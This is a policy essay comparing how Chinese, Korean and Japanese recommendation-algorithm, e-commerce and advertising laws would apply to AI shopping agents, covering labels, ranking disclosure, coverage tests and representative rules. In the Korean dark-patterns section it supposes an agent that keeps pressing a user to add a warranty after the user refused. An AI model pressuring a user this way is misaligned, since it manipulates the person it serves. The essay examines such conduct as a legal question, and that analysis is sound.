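# What Chinese, Korean and Japanese recommendation-algorithm rules show about governing AI shopping agents

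## The recommendation laws and the new shopping agents

Recommendation-algorithm rules govern how online services select, order and present what each user sees. China, South Korea and Japan all apply such rules to online shopping. Five kinds of duty recur: labels that tell shoppers what they are looking at; an opt-out from recommendations based on personal characteristics; filing an algorithm's details with a regulator, or reporting to one regularly; bans on manipulated rankings; and limits on charging people different prices for the same thing. China imposes all five in one regulation, while Korea and Japan impose some of them through other kinds of law.

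Officials wrote most of these rules for online shops in which a person browses, compares and buys. Companies now offer shopping agents, which are AI software that searches for, compares or buys goods and services on a person's behalf. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which these agents carry out some or all of the steps. An agent can make the choice that older software only influenced. This raises the questions of whether rules made for recommendations would bind agents, and whether several years of applying those rules offer any guidance on how to regulate agents.

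### How a shop's recommender works

Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's Chinese marketplaces, list more than 2 billion products, according to *存量时代的双11* (刘, 2026), a report on Alibaba's plans for the annual Singles' Day sale around 11 November. A recommender is software that narrows such a catalogue to the few dozen items shown on one person's screen.

A fast, rough search first pulls hundreds or thousands of candidate products from the catalogue. These match the words the shopper typed, resemble products the shopper looked at before, or sold well to people with similar habits.

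It then scores each candidate with a statistical model that estimates how likely this shopper is to click on the product and to buy it. The model uses data about the product, such as its price, reviews and sales, and about the person. 刘 describes the conventional method as inference from behaviour, which predicts a shopper's interests from past searches and clicks and from the patterns of similar people.

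The software then ranks the candidates by score and applies any adjustments the company has added. It may drop sold-out goods, break up a run of near-identical shoes, or move up products that are in a promotion. A company that wanted to push its own brands could add a bonus to their scores at this stage.

The shop adds advertisements last. Sellers bid for places on the page, and a common method ranks them by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose one seller bids 2 yuan per click for a product with a 3% chance of a click, and another bids 5 yuan for one with a 1% chance. The first ad has an expected value to the shop of 0.06 yuan each time it appears and the second 0.05, so the lower bid wins the place. The paid items appear among the unpaid ones, and the shop uses whatever the shopper does next as data for the next round of scoring.

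The five duties affect different parts of this process. An opt-out removes the personal data from the scoring. A ban on manipulated rankings limits the company's own adjustments, and a label marks the places in the ranking that sellers paid for. Pricing rules apply when a shop uses the same predictions to decide who gets a discount. Filing covers the whole system.

Recommenders have been moving beyond simply inferring what people want from their behaviour. In March 2026 Alibaba's marketplace team published a paper on AIGQ, a generative model that writes new search phrases for people who open Taobao's home page. 刘 reports that in a 30-day test, 37.3% of the product categories its phrases brought up had never been reached by Alibaba's other recommendation algorithms, and orders through the phrases rose by 10.31% against the comparison system. An Alibaba advertising tool launched in August works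 similarly. For example, a woman searches Taobao for a concert, and the system infers that she may need something to wear and shows her an advertisement for a dress. The software has guessed at a need she never expressed, but she still sees the dress and decides to buy it.

### What a shopping agent does differently

A shopping agent starts from an instruction. 김 (2026), in *추석 장 봐줘" 한마디에 구매·결제까지…AI 쇼핑 현실로*, gives an example from the weeks before Chuseok, the Korean harvest holiday. The user asks for the ingredients of braised ribs and glass noodles for a family of four, for no more than 150,000 won. The agent works out the ingredients and quantities, searches for products within the budget, compares them, fills a basket and carries on to the purchase, whereas a chatbot would have stopped at the recipe and the shopping list.

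Some shops offer an application programming interface (API), which lets the agent exchange data directly with the shop's software. Otherwise the agent can operate the website much as a person would. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, has its own browser for sites without an API. Some agents ask the user to confirm before payment, and Korean companies are considering making that step standard.

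Switching off personal data would affect recommenders and shopping agents differently, which matters for regulators. A recommender needs a history of behaviour because the shopper has usually told it little, but without personal data it can fall back on bestsellers and search terms. An agent works from the shopper's stated request, though it may also draw on stored information about the person, and it cannot do the job if it may not use details such as shoe size, address or budget.

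Agents also change what shoppers see. A search page shows dozens of items, and a shop can label the paid ones "advertisement", but an agent may name a single product in a sentence. 郭 (2026), in *AI导购，要让消费者看得明明白白*, describes a shopper who asks an assistant to recommend headphones. The answer may be the best-reviewed pair, or it may reflect a deal between the platform and a seller, or text that the model picked up from the web, and the shopper cannot tell which.

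Agents also affect how platforms earn money. Search advertising is a major source of revenue for Naver, Korea's largest web portal, and Coupang, the other leading shopping platform, relies on customers who search and compare inside its own app. Nam (2026), in *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping*, explains that an agent carries its user past both the advertisements and the personalised recommendations. It also leaves none of the usual data on what a person searched for, clicked on, skipped or put in the basket, which the scoring stage depends on. An agent's operator can earn money from commissions instead. Doubao, the assistant of the Chinese company ByteDance, charges merchants in its local-services business a fee for each completed sale and, according to the company, takes no payment for position. 郭 objects that a fee per sale still gives a platform a reason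 to favour goods with high commissions. That incentive seems real to me, though 郭 offers no evidence that Doubao has acted on it.

Sellers may also have to change what they publish. Wang Qiang, a vice-president of Alibaba's wholesale site 1688, expects that once buyers and sellers both have agents, a product will need standardised specifications, traceable quality and dependable delivery records in a form that software can read. He made the remark in *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华网) on AI in that year's Singles' Day sale.

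### The agents in use in late 2026

Who runs the agent matters for almost every rule. A platform-owned agent belongs to the company that runs the marketplace, while an outside agent buys from marketplaces its owner does not control. Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and OpenAI's Dots illustrate the range.

Qwen is a platform-owned agent when it shops on Taobao. Alibaba connected it to the marketplace for Singles' Day 2026, 新华网 reports, while the rival retailer JD.com gave its own assistant, Dongdong, a full role in the sale. The separate Qwen app acts as a personal assistant in more than 20 service areas, including shopping, local services and travel, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), a report on Alibaba's quarterly results. ByteDance placed Doubao inside the mall of Douyin, its short-video app, so Doubao is also platform-owned when it sells there.

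The Chinese usage figures are very large, but they don't show how many people regularly buy through AI. *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？* (象先志, 2026) reports that Alibaba counted nearly 140 million people who had tried AI shopping through the Qwen app by the end of February 2026, and 250 million by its August results. These totals count everyone who has ever tried it, many of them during a Lunar New Year giveaway worth up to 3 billion yuan, and Alibaba has not disclosed how many came back to buy again. In September Doubao averaged more than 200 million daily users and Qwen more than 62 million, but those counts cover all uses of the apps. Only about 27% of Qwen's new users in September were still using it three days later. A trade association found that nearly 80% of Chinese consumers consult AI tools when they shop (cited in 郭), but asking for advice is very different from letting AI make the purchase.

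The most visible shopping agent in Korea is an outside one, OpenAI's Dots. OpenAI announced on 3 December 2026 that Dots would work with a group of Korean businesses that includes the cosmetics chain Olive Young, the fashion retailer Musinsa, the marketplace Gmarket and the grocer Kurly. Nam adds that the retailer SSG.com accepts orders from agents, while Coupang requires them to get its approval first and Naver has blocked some agents but not Dots. In September, Korean companies were still preparing their own agents. The telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao each lead a consortium in a government programme that aims to bring AI to the whole population, and 김 describes plans to link their assistants to shopping and card payments. Neither report gives the number of people who buy through agents in Korea.

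Japanese companies have published sales figures, although most of them describe AI features in general. LINE Yahoo, which runs the marketplace Yahoo! Shopping and an agent called Agent i, said that 22% of the marketplace's transaction value came through AI and that users of its AI features were 1.7 times as likely to buy as non-users (鳥栖, 2026, *LINEヤフーのAI戦略とEC活用の現在地*). People who use AI features may already be closer to buying, so the second figure does not show that the features caused the purchases. Rakuten, a rival marketplace, reported that sales through an AI product-discovery feed in its app grew 163-fold in about nine months (鳥栖, 2026, *AI経由の流通総額163倍、コスト35億円削減*). Growth that large usually starts from a very small base. The feed is also a recommender in the sense described above.

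Japanese shoppers seem to want AI to help them shop more than they want it to shop for them. In a survey by Rakuten Insight, Rakuten's research arm, 25% of respondents had used AI when buying something and 53% wanted it as a search tool (大嶋, 2026, *AIを活用した購買行動率は25%*). When the AI's suggestion clashed with their instinct, 48.8% said they had followed their instinct.

### Three regulatory approaches

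China regulates algorithms specifically through the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), coordinates enforcement, which it shares with the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the regulator for competition, prices and advertising, and with the telecommunications and public security authorities. In English translation (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), the Provisions cover generative, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making algorithms that provide information to users. Which agents fall under these categories is a separate legal question.

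The 2022 Provisions also cover matters that ordinary shop law rarely does. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 17 lets users delete the tags a service has attached to them. The penalties are modest. For breaches of the articles on labels, opt-outs, ranking and filing, where no other law sets a punishment, regulators first issue a warning and order the company to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Regulators punish unfair pricing under whatever other laws apply, and China's e-commerce, privacy and pricing statutes all overlap with the Provisions. In May 2026 three agencies added the Agent Opinions, a policy document on AI agents.

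South Korea relies on competition and consumer law, and the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) enforces both. The main consumer statute for online shops is the Act on Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce (the Korean E-Commerce Act), which the National Assembly amended on 30 December 2025. *E-Commerce Act Amendments to Strengthen Platform Accountability and Consumer Protection* (2026), a note by the law firm Yoon & Yang, describes the changes. Online shops that post customer reviews must disclose how long they display them, how they rate them, when they delete them and how a reviewer can object. The maximum administrative fine doubles for deceiving consumers and for "dark patterns", page designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. The KFTC can also issue emergency orders more easily. It no longer has to show that consumers have already lost money, and it can halt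 a particular practice without closing the business. These rules apply whether an algorithm, a person or an agent did the deceiving.

Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms (the Transparency Act), in force since February 2021, requires large platforms to disclose their terms of trade, set up fair internal procedures and send a yearly report with a self-assessment to the industry ministry, METI. METI reviews the report after hearing from sellers, consumers and academics. The Act binds only the platforms, Japanese or foreign, that the government designates in online malls, app stores and digital advertising. METI's summary, *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms*, calls the approach "co-regulation", in which the state sets a framework and leaves the details to the companies. If a company fails to disclose, METI can issue a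 public recommendation, then an order, and breaching the order brings a penalty. For poor internal procedures, METI can only issue a recommendation. Suspected breaches of competition law go to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC).

The table compares the main instrument in each country on the five duties. The Chinese column is based on the text that Toner and colleagues translated, the Korean column on the amendments that Yoon & Yang describe together with general competition law, and the Japanese column on METI's summary. "None" means that the instrument contains no such duty, though privacy, advertising or competition statutes may still cover the same conduct.

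| Duty | China (2022 Provisions; CAC, SAMR and others) | South Korea (Korean E-Commerce Act and competition law; KFTC) | Japan (Transparency Act; METI, JFTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Tell users clearly that an algorithm makes the recommendations and how it broadly works; mark AI-generated content | None for recommendations in the 2025 amendments; shops must disclose how they handle reviews | None for individual items |
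| Opt-out | Yes: an option without personal targeting, or an off switch | None in the 2025 amendments | None |
| Filing or reporting | Filing within 10 working days, for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people | No filing of algorithms; large overseas sellers must name a legal representative in Korea | No filing of algorithms; yearly report with self-assessment |
| Ranking | Ban on manipulating search results and on unreasonable restrictions against other services | No rule written for rankings; general bans on unfair competition and on deceiving consumers | Disclosure of the main factors that decide rankings; referral of suspected competition breaches |
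| Pricing | Ban on unreasonable differences in price or terms based on a shopper's habits | None on personalised pricing in the 2025 amendments | None |

The three countries' rules also protect different groups. China's notice and off switch are for users of the service, Korea's review rules are for consumers, and Japan's disclosures go largely to business users, meaning sellers who depend on a marketplace for customers. An outside agent complicates all three because it reads the shop's pages in the shopper's place. A notice beside a marketplace's rankings will reach the buyer only if the agent passes it on, and none of the duties in the table explicitly requires that.

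## Which shopping agents the laws cover

One country's law can cover a shopping agent that another's does not, because each law uses a different test. China's 2022 Provisions apply to a company based on what its software does. Japan's Transparency Act applies once METI has put the company on a list, based mainly on sales. Korea's E-Commerce Act applies according to the company's role in a sale, as seller or go-between.

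### China: software that provides information

Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions covers anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, it defines that technology as five types of algorithm "and other such" technologies used "to provide information to users". An ordinary shopping agent matches several of the five, since it filters search results, ranks what is left and generates text about it. Article 2 sets no minimum size and applies the same test to platform-owned and outside agents.

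The phrase about information is hard to apply to some shopping agents. An agent that lists three pairs of headphones and asks which one to buy has provided information on any reading. This is less clear when the user has told the agent to buy the best pair under 300 yuan without checking back, because the agent searches, chooses and pays, and the user sees nothing until the parcel arrives.

On a narrow reading, this agent provides no information in the relevant sense, since it sends an order to the seller and the user gets headphones. It will presumably send a receipt too, but if that were enough, the Provisions would cover almost any online service that uses an algorithm, including a bank that screens a transfer for fraud and then confirms it. Several articles are also written for services that display content. Article 11 deals with front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows, and Article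 14 with interference in how information appears. It is unclear what either would require of an agent that displays nothing.

The wide reading relies on the fifth type in the list, dispatching and decision-making algorithms. Such software assigns couriers to deliveries, and Article 20 sets duties for services that dispatch work. The software chooses the job rather than offering the courier a list, and the information is simply the job that appears on the courier's phone. If that counts, a message that the headphones are on their way should count too. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the courier needs the details to act, while the shopper does not have to do anything with a receipt. That difference is real, but it is a weak reason for an exemption.

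Article 23 also supports the wide reading. It directs regulators to grade services partly by the "degree of interference in users' activities", and an agent that spends the user's money interferes more than a list does. On the narrow reading, a company could escape its duties by removing the confirmation step, so the most intrusive version of its product would carry the fewest obligations. The wide reading seems better, though the wording does not require it. Article 34 leaves interpretation to the CAC, together with SAMR and the industry and public security ministries, so those agencies could settle the question.

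In 2026 advice to multinationals, the law firm Reed Smith puts AI agents under the 2022 Provisions and also under separate Chinese rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, images and sound. The firm expects regulators to treat an agent offered to customers as a service to the public, which would bring filing duties. Its advice concerns business agents in general and does not discuss the wording of Article 2. Still, it suggests that the dispute over that wording matters less, because the generative AI rules would probably apply to a silent buyer built on a language model even if the Provisions did not. The company would then avoid the duties specific to recommendation, such as the opt-out and the ban on manipulated rankings.

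### Japan: marketplaces on a list

Japan's Transparency Act applies in two steps. First, a service must be a "digital platform". Article 2 defines this as an online forum, meant for many people, that continuously displays sellers' goods or services. The forum must also have a network effect, such as more sellers attracting more buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. METI, the ministry that administers the Act, then designates individual operators. A Cabinet Order sets the business categories and the minimum size for each, using measures such as total sales on the platform and number of users. An operator that reaches the minimum size must notify METI. Under Article 4, the government must keep designation to the minimum necessary.

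The threshold for designating an online mall under Japan's digital transparency law is 300 billion yen in annual domestic sales, according to the METI statement summarised in MLex's *EBay Japan designated under Japan digital transparency law* (2026). eBay Japan runs Qoo10, a marketplace for beauty and fashion products, and its sales passed the threshold in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. METI announced the designation on 12 June. The company's first report, on the current fiscal year, is due in 2027.

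eBay Japan joined Amazon Japan, Rakuten and LY Corporation, the company behind LINE Yahoo's marketplace. The ministry's own overview, METI's *Digital Platforms*, also lists Google, Meta, LY and TikTok for advertising on their own services, and Google again as an advertising intermediary. App stores left the Act in December 2025, when a separate law on smartphone software took over.

The list has no category for agents. An agent that answers one person's request does not continuously display anything, and a seller whose website it visits is not using the agent to sell. An agent with a standing catalogue of partner merchants comes closer to the definition, because more merchants would make it more useful to shoppers and more shoppers would attract merchants. But METI could designate it only if it fitted an existing category or the government added a new one by Cabinet Order. A threshold as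 high as the one for malls would probably still exclude most new agents.

The Act can cover an agent that a designated company builds into its own mall, as LY could with Agent i on Yahoo! Shopping. Article 5 requires the company to tell shoppers what search, viewing and purchase data it collects and on what conditions it uses them. That duty should also apply to purchases through the agent. When the mall displays goods in ranked order, the company must also disclose the main factors behind the ranking, but there is no ranking to explain when the agent names only one pair of headphones.

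Japanese officials are also looking at agents through consumer policy. 消費者委員会's *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第6回）議事録* (2026), the minutes of a Consumer Commission panel on AI, record a hearing on 17 July with the LY executive in charge of AI agents. At the same meeting, the panel discussed obstacles to consumers making their own decisions. The Transparency Act focuses on sellers and barely addresses this subject.

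### South Korea: sellers, brokers and foreign firms

The Korean E-Commerce Act sorts companies by role. Its English text, *Act on the Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce* (2002, as amended to February 2024), uses the term "mail order" for selling by giving information and taking orders at a distance, including online. The seller is a "mail order distributor". A "mail order broker" brings buyer and seller together by letting them use a "cybermall" or by other methods set out in a Prime Ministerial Decree.

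Sellers have the most duties. They must identify themselves, explain the terms before the contract and confirm the order. Brokers must warn consumers that they are not a party to the sale, and a brokerage business must normally identify a business seller to the consumer before the order. If a brokerage business takes the order or the payment itself, Article 20-3 requires it to perform some of the seller's duties, such as confirming the order or letting the buyer correct a mistake, when the seller fails to.

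The KFTC (공정거래위원회) said in its 2021 draft rewrite of the Act, *전자상거래 등에서의 소비자보호에 관한 법률 전부개정법률안*, that the law assumed traditional mail order and did not reflect newer patterns of trade. The law professor 홍 likewise traces the Act's terms and structure to the conditions of 2002 in *「전자상거래등에서의 소비자보호에 관한 법률 전면개정안」의 쟁점에 대한 검토*. The mail-order categories were still in the Act in 2024.

An agent that gathers offers from partner shops and takes the order in its own chat window looks like a broker. One that visits another company's mall and clicks the buttons is closer to a personal assistant, and the Act has no category for a company that acts for the buyer. Broad wording in the decree on "other methods" could bring agents that run no mall of their own under the Act.

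Two prohibitions apply more broadly than the broker rules. Article 21 bars any business engaged in electronic commerce from using false or exaggerated information to win customers or close deals. Article 21-2 bans several dark patterns on an "online interface", defined as a medium between a consumer and a business, such as a website or app. A company that sells subscriptions to its agent online is plausibly engaged in electronic commerce, and a chat window fits the definition of an interface fairly well. If so, an agent that kept pressing a user to add a warranty after the user refused could break the ban on repeated requests.

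**Foreign companies and the representative rule.** Many agents that Koreans might use come from abroad, and from 21 January 2027 large foreign firms must name a representative in Korea. The KFTC published its guidelines on 18 November 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, a company must comply if it meets any one of these tests:

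- its worldwide sales in the previous year were at least 1 trillion won (about $751 million);
- its sites averaged at least 1 million Korean users a month in the last three months of that year;
- it broke the Act in a way that caused or threatened serious harm to consumers, and the KFTC ordered it to hand over reports or other material.

The rule covers firms with no address or office in Korea (양, 2026, *알리·테무 등 해외쇼핑몰, 내년부터 국내 대리인 지정해야…한국어 전화 응대도 필수*). If such a firm controls a Korean company, it must choose its representative from among the companies it controls. The representative must pass on messages and handle complaints and disputes, and staff must answer the telephone in Korean from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on business days. The KFTC will allow a three-month grace period, but Lee notes that companies must still appoint a representative by 21 January.

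Lee names OpenAI among the companies that must appoint a representative, and the KFTC consulted OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu on the guidelines. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI is a broker when its agent Dots buys something. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial Amendment to the Act on Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce* describes the duty as applying to overseas mail-order businesses and marketplace intermediaries, and a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to Koreans online already seems to be a mail-order business. OpenAI could therefore need a representative for its own subscriptions even if the law gave it no role in the purchases Dots makes.

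Several Korean laws can require companies to name a domestic representative, and these roles are easy to confuse. The reporter Son found that OpenAI has already named one under the privacy law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has its own requirement for AI companies, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. Its thresholds include 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or an average of 1 million Korean users a day. The representative under that act deals with the government on matters such as safety measures for the most advanced models. A shopper with a complaint about an order would need the representative under the Korean E-Commerce Act.

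### One request for headphones

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy wireless headphones for no more than 300 yuan, or about 60,000 won or 6,000 yen. The table shows which company each country's main law binds, depending on how the agent reaches the shop. Privacy, advertising and competition laws may add other duties.

| Who runs the agent and how it buys | China (2022 Provisions) | South Korea (Korean E-Commerce Act) | Japan (Transparency Act) |
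|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-owned agent | The platform | The platform, as broker or seller | The platform, if METI has designated it |
| Outside agent with an official connection | The agent's operator; unclear for the shop | The shop; also the operator if it counts as a broker | The shop, if designated; not the operator |
| Outside agent that operates the shop's screens | The agent's operator and the shop | The shop; the operator is probably not a broker | The shop, if designated; not the operator |

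When a platform owns the agent, as Alibaba does with Qwen on Taobao, it is responsible for what the agent picks, subject to the doubt about silent purchases. A Korean marketplace is a broker whether the order comes through its search page or its assistant, but it is the seller if the headphones come from its own stock. LY has duties under Japan's Transparency Act for Yahoo! Shopping, but a mall with yearly sales of 200 billion yen could run an identical agent and have none under that law.

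When an outside agent uses a shop's official connection, the shop's software sends it a list of matching headphones and the agent picks from them. In China, the agent's operator is clearly covered if it shows the user some options. The shop also ranks the headphones, but for another company's software, and Article 2 does not specify whether that counts as providing information to a user. If it does not, the Provisions might not cover a list that the shop had skewed towards its own brand, and the agent's operator might not notice the bias.

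In Korea, coverage depends on where the user places the order. If a user ordered and paid for headphones from Gmarket inside Dots, OpenAI would look like a broker alongside Gmarket. If Dots passed the user to Gmarket's checkout, OpenAI would have a much stronger case that it is not a broker.

The third agent loads the shop's pages and clicks through them, as Meta's Muse can with its own browser. A Korean shop would still display the seller's name, the return terms and the order confirmation, and so meet the Act's requirements even if only the agent reads them. The agent's operator has no clear duty to pass this information on to the shopper unless it counts as a broker. Chinese law handles this case more easily, because the 2022 Provisions cover the operator whether or not it has a relationship with the shop.

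The widest gap is in Japan. When an outside agent buys from a mall below the 300 billion yen threshold, neither the mall nor the agent's operator has any duties under the Transparency Act. In Korea, the seller always has the basic duties of a sale, but no company has to explain why the agent chose one product over another. China requires the operator to publish in general terms how its algorithm works, unless the agent buys without showing the shopper any options and regulators read the rules narrowly.

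## Labels for paid placement and AI-generated content

A shopper reading a product recommendation may want to know whether a seller paid for it, how the software chose it, and whether a person or a machine wrote it. Regulators use a separate label for each, so a service can label every answer as AI-generated without disclosing who paid or why one product came first.

| Label | China | South Korea | Japan |
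|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an advertisement" | E-Commerce Law, Article 40; Internet Advertising Measures, Article 9; 2026 rules on online reviews | Fair Labeling and Advertising Act, with the KFTC's endorsement guidelines | 2023 ban on hidden advertising |
| "This is how we rank" | 2022 Provisions, Article 16 | None in the Korean E-Commerce Act | Transparency Act, Article 5, for designated platforms |
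| "AI made this" | 2022 Provisions, Article 9; AI-content labelling measures of September 2025 | AI Basic Act, Article 31 | No general duty |

### "This is an advertisement"

Article 40 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires a marketplace to put a conspicuous "advertisement" mark on any product whose seller bid for its position. The market regulator SAMR applies the same rule to all online publishers through Article 9 of its Internet Advertising Measures, *互联网广告管理办法* (2023). Article 9 also requires the mark on posts that present promotion as product knowledge, personal experience or a consumer test and include a shopping link.

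SAMR's August 2024 enforcement guidelines, *互联网广告可识别性执法指南*, assign responsibility to an advertisement's publisher, normally the user who posts it. The platform becomes the publisher if it takes steps such as using an algorithm to alter the natural ranking or attaching a shopping link, and the result amounts to an advertisement. A clear spoken notice can be used instead of a text label, which would suit a voice assistant.

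Fines can be very small. The market regulator in Hebi, Henan province, described one case in *某网红探店违法发布广告案* (2025). In December 2023 its monitors found a Douyin video of a visit to a home-textiles shop, with a shopping link and no "advertisement" mark. The local influencer who posted it admitted that the brand had hired them to make it and paid a commission. The law allowed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but officials imposed 2,000, citing a first offence and a small audience. The 2024 guidelines let officials waive the penalty for a minor first breach that the publisher corrects in time.

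On 8 June 2026 the CAC and SAMR added rules for people who review products online, according to *通过网络测评推销并附加购物链接应标明“广告”* (2026), a report by the state-run site 中国网. Reviewers must disclose any sponsorship or other interest in the product, and a review that sells through a shopping link must be marked "advertisement". If the reviewer tested nothing, the review must carry a notice such as "personal experience only". Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University, told Legal Daily for *让网络测评经得起“测”与“评”* (2026) that even with this notice, a reviewer who invents facts or hides a commercial deal breaks advertising and competition law.

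These rules probably don't bind a shopping agent that compares headphones for one user. The definition in *Guidelines for Online Review Activities*, as translated by Mok (2026), requires the reviewer to publish the results on the internet, and a private answer is hard to call a publication. Agents do routinely meet other parts of the definition, such as comparing data and citing professional tests. The rules do bind the people whose reviews the agent reads, but their disclosures may not reach the shopper. If five reviewers disclose their sponsors and the agent condenses their reviews into "reviewers praise the battery life", the shopper sees none of the disclosures.

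South Korea treats a hidden endorsement as deceptive advertising under the Fair Labeling and Advertising Act. The December 2024 version of the KFTC's endorsement guidelines requires bloggers to disclose payment in the title or at the start of a post, and also covers payment that depends on later sales through a link. In March 2025 the KFTC fined Kakao Entertainment 390 million won for promoting its music through social media channels without telling followers that it was behind the channels.

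Japan has banned hidden advertising since 1 October 2023, under its law against misleading representations. The Consumer Affairs Agency enforces the ban against the business whose product is promoted, not against the influencer who promotes it. Its first order under the ban, in June 2024, concerned a Tokyo clinic that had offered patients cheaper flu vaccinations in return for high ratings on Google Maps. The agency can order a business to stop hidden advertising, but it cannot impose the surcharge that it can impose for false claims about quality or price.

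The Japanese and Korean rules would treat a sales commission differently. Japan's ban depends on whether the seller helped decide what the recommendation contains. A hotel that pays an assistant's operator 12% of each booking has no say in what the assistant writes, so the ban probably would not apply. Korea's guidelines depend on whether the person recommending has a financial interest, which a commission creates. Whether they apply would also depend on the KFTC treating an AI assistant, or the company behind it, as an endorser.

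### "This is how we rank"

Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions requires a service to tell users clearly that an algorithm makes its recommendations, and to publish the algorithm's "basic principles, purposes and motives" (in Toner and colleagues' wording) and main mechanisms. The article does not mention payment, so a company could describe its ranking as a mixture of relevance, price and reviews, leave out its commission, and reasonably argue that it had complied.

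Japan's rule covers fewer companies but handles this point better. Article 5 of the Transparency Act requires a designated platform to tell both shoppers and sellers the main ranking factors and whether advertising fees "or other monies" from sellers may influence the ranking. That wording easily covers a sales commission. If LY's agent returned a ranked list on Yahoo! Shopping and commissions affected the order, LY would have to disclose that.

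The KFTC's 2021 draft rewrite of the Korean E-Commerce Act would similarly have required platforms to separate advertisements from search results and publish their main ranking criteria. The December 2025 amendments left out the ranking requirement.

Chat assistants' explanations of their rankings are very easy to obtain but hard to trust. *豆包开始对商家“抽佣”* (吴, 2026) describes a reporter asking Doubao for hotels on 20 August 2026. Its reply described applying the user's location and budget first, then distance to the metro and public reviews, and finally details such as lifts and laundry rooms. This is clearer than most published ranking policies, but a language model can write a plausible account of its choice even if the software made that choice differently. Regulators would need the company's own description and some way of checking it.

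### "AI made this"

China has the most detailed rules on marking AI-made content. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required a visible mark for people and a hidden one in the file's metadata for software. A video needs a visible notice on its opening frame and near the player. The hidden mark identifies the service that generated the file and records the file's content number. Platforms that distribute the file must check for this mark and add their own warnings. Article 9 of the 2022 Provisions had already required recommendation services to label unmarked AI content before passing it on.

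The CAC began enforcing the measures within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced action against a batch of apps, according to Gong and Wang in *China TMT*. Some had generated content without visible or hidden marks, and others had distributed files without checking for them. The regulator called in the operators, set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores.

Advertising officials have moved more slowly. The 2024 guidelines only encourage publishers to disclose that they made an advertisement with AI. Shanghai's market regulator went further in its 31 December guidance for platforms, *关于促进互联网平台广告规范健康发展的指导意见* (2025). Publishers there should declare the use of AI, and platforms may not blur advertisements with other content by calling the advertisements "recommended" or "popular". The second rule matters more for shopping agents, since an assistant would naturally use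 the word "recommended". *应对AI广告新挑战* (戴, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 a SAMR official promised faster rule revisions and a set of short compliance guides to deal with AI-generated advertising and other new formats.

An AI label does not prevent false claims. A company in Beijing's Changping district used an AI-generated livestream host to sell ordinary food, claiming that it strengthened immunity. Officials fined the company 5,000 yuan for the health claim, in a case that SAMR publicised on 7 September 2026. Legal Daily's report, *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护* (2026), does not mention a labelling offence. The newspaper also found AI-made videos that imitated news bulletins to sell slimming and sleep products. Some carried an AI notice, but this would not have told viewers that the bulletin was an advertisement.

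Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and to mark what it generates. Realistic fakes must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise. The maximum fine is 30 million won, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require labelling.

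### Labels that people stop reading

Sellers often shrink the AI mark to tiny text in a corner. The national standard that accompanies the labelling measures sets a minimum text height for marks on images and video, and in a Legal Daily report the lawyer Li Dawei calls tiny corner text a typical breach. Wang Jun, a Beijing advertising lawyer, overstates the gap in the same report by saying that sellers can do this because no detailed rule fixes the mark's size or position. Wang is more convincing on why the fines deter so little. Officials calculate many of them from the advertising fee, which they often cannot establish, and sellers can close an account as soon as complaints arrive.

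Some research outside Asia shows that a label's wording and placement matter. *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. People who saw "paid advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements than people who saw "sponsored link" or "ad". *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) showed 242 people an advertisement written as a news article, and fewer than 8% recognised what it was. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment in the same paper, more readers noticed a label in the middle of the article than one at the top. These studies suggest that regulators can't assume people have seen a label just because it is on the page, but both used pages in English, so they don't show how often shoppers on Taobao or Coupang notice one.

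Users have good reason to ignore a label that never changes, and a better design would not fix that. If every answer in a chat app has "generated by AI" beneath it, the notice does not help users tell one answer from another. They may then ignore a notice that matters as well. If an assistant put "contains advertising" in the same grey line as its AI notice, the advertising notice would probably lose much of its benefit. The AI notice could stay fixed in the interface, with the commercial notice beside the product it concerns.

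### Why a chat answer escapes the advertising rule

The Chinese advertising rule works well on a search page, where the shop has an unpaid ranking, some sellers pay to move up, and the shop marks their products. Doubao's answer to a request for a hotel lacks some of these elements. According to Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, ByteDance's position is that merchants pay only a fee on completed sales and cannot buy influence over the ranking. *豆包回应“推荐酒店要收费”* (林, 2026) quotes his post of 10 August 2026, which responded to online complaints about paid hotel recommendations.

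If that is accurate, no hotel bid for its place, so the rule on paid ranking does not apply. The rule on altering the natural ranking is also awkward to apply. Unlike a search page, an assistant that writes a fresh answer to each question has no unpaid order for an official to compare with the displayed one.

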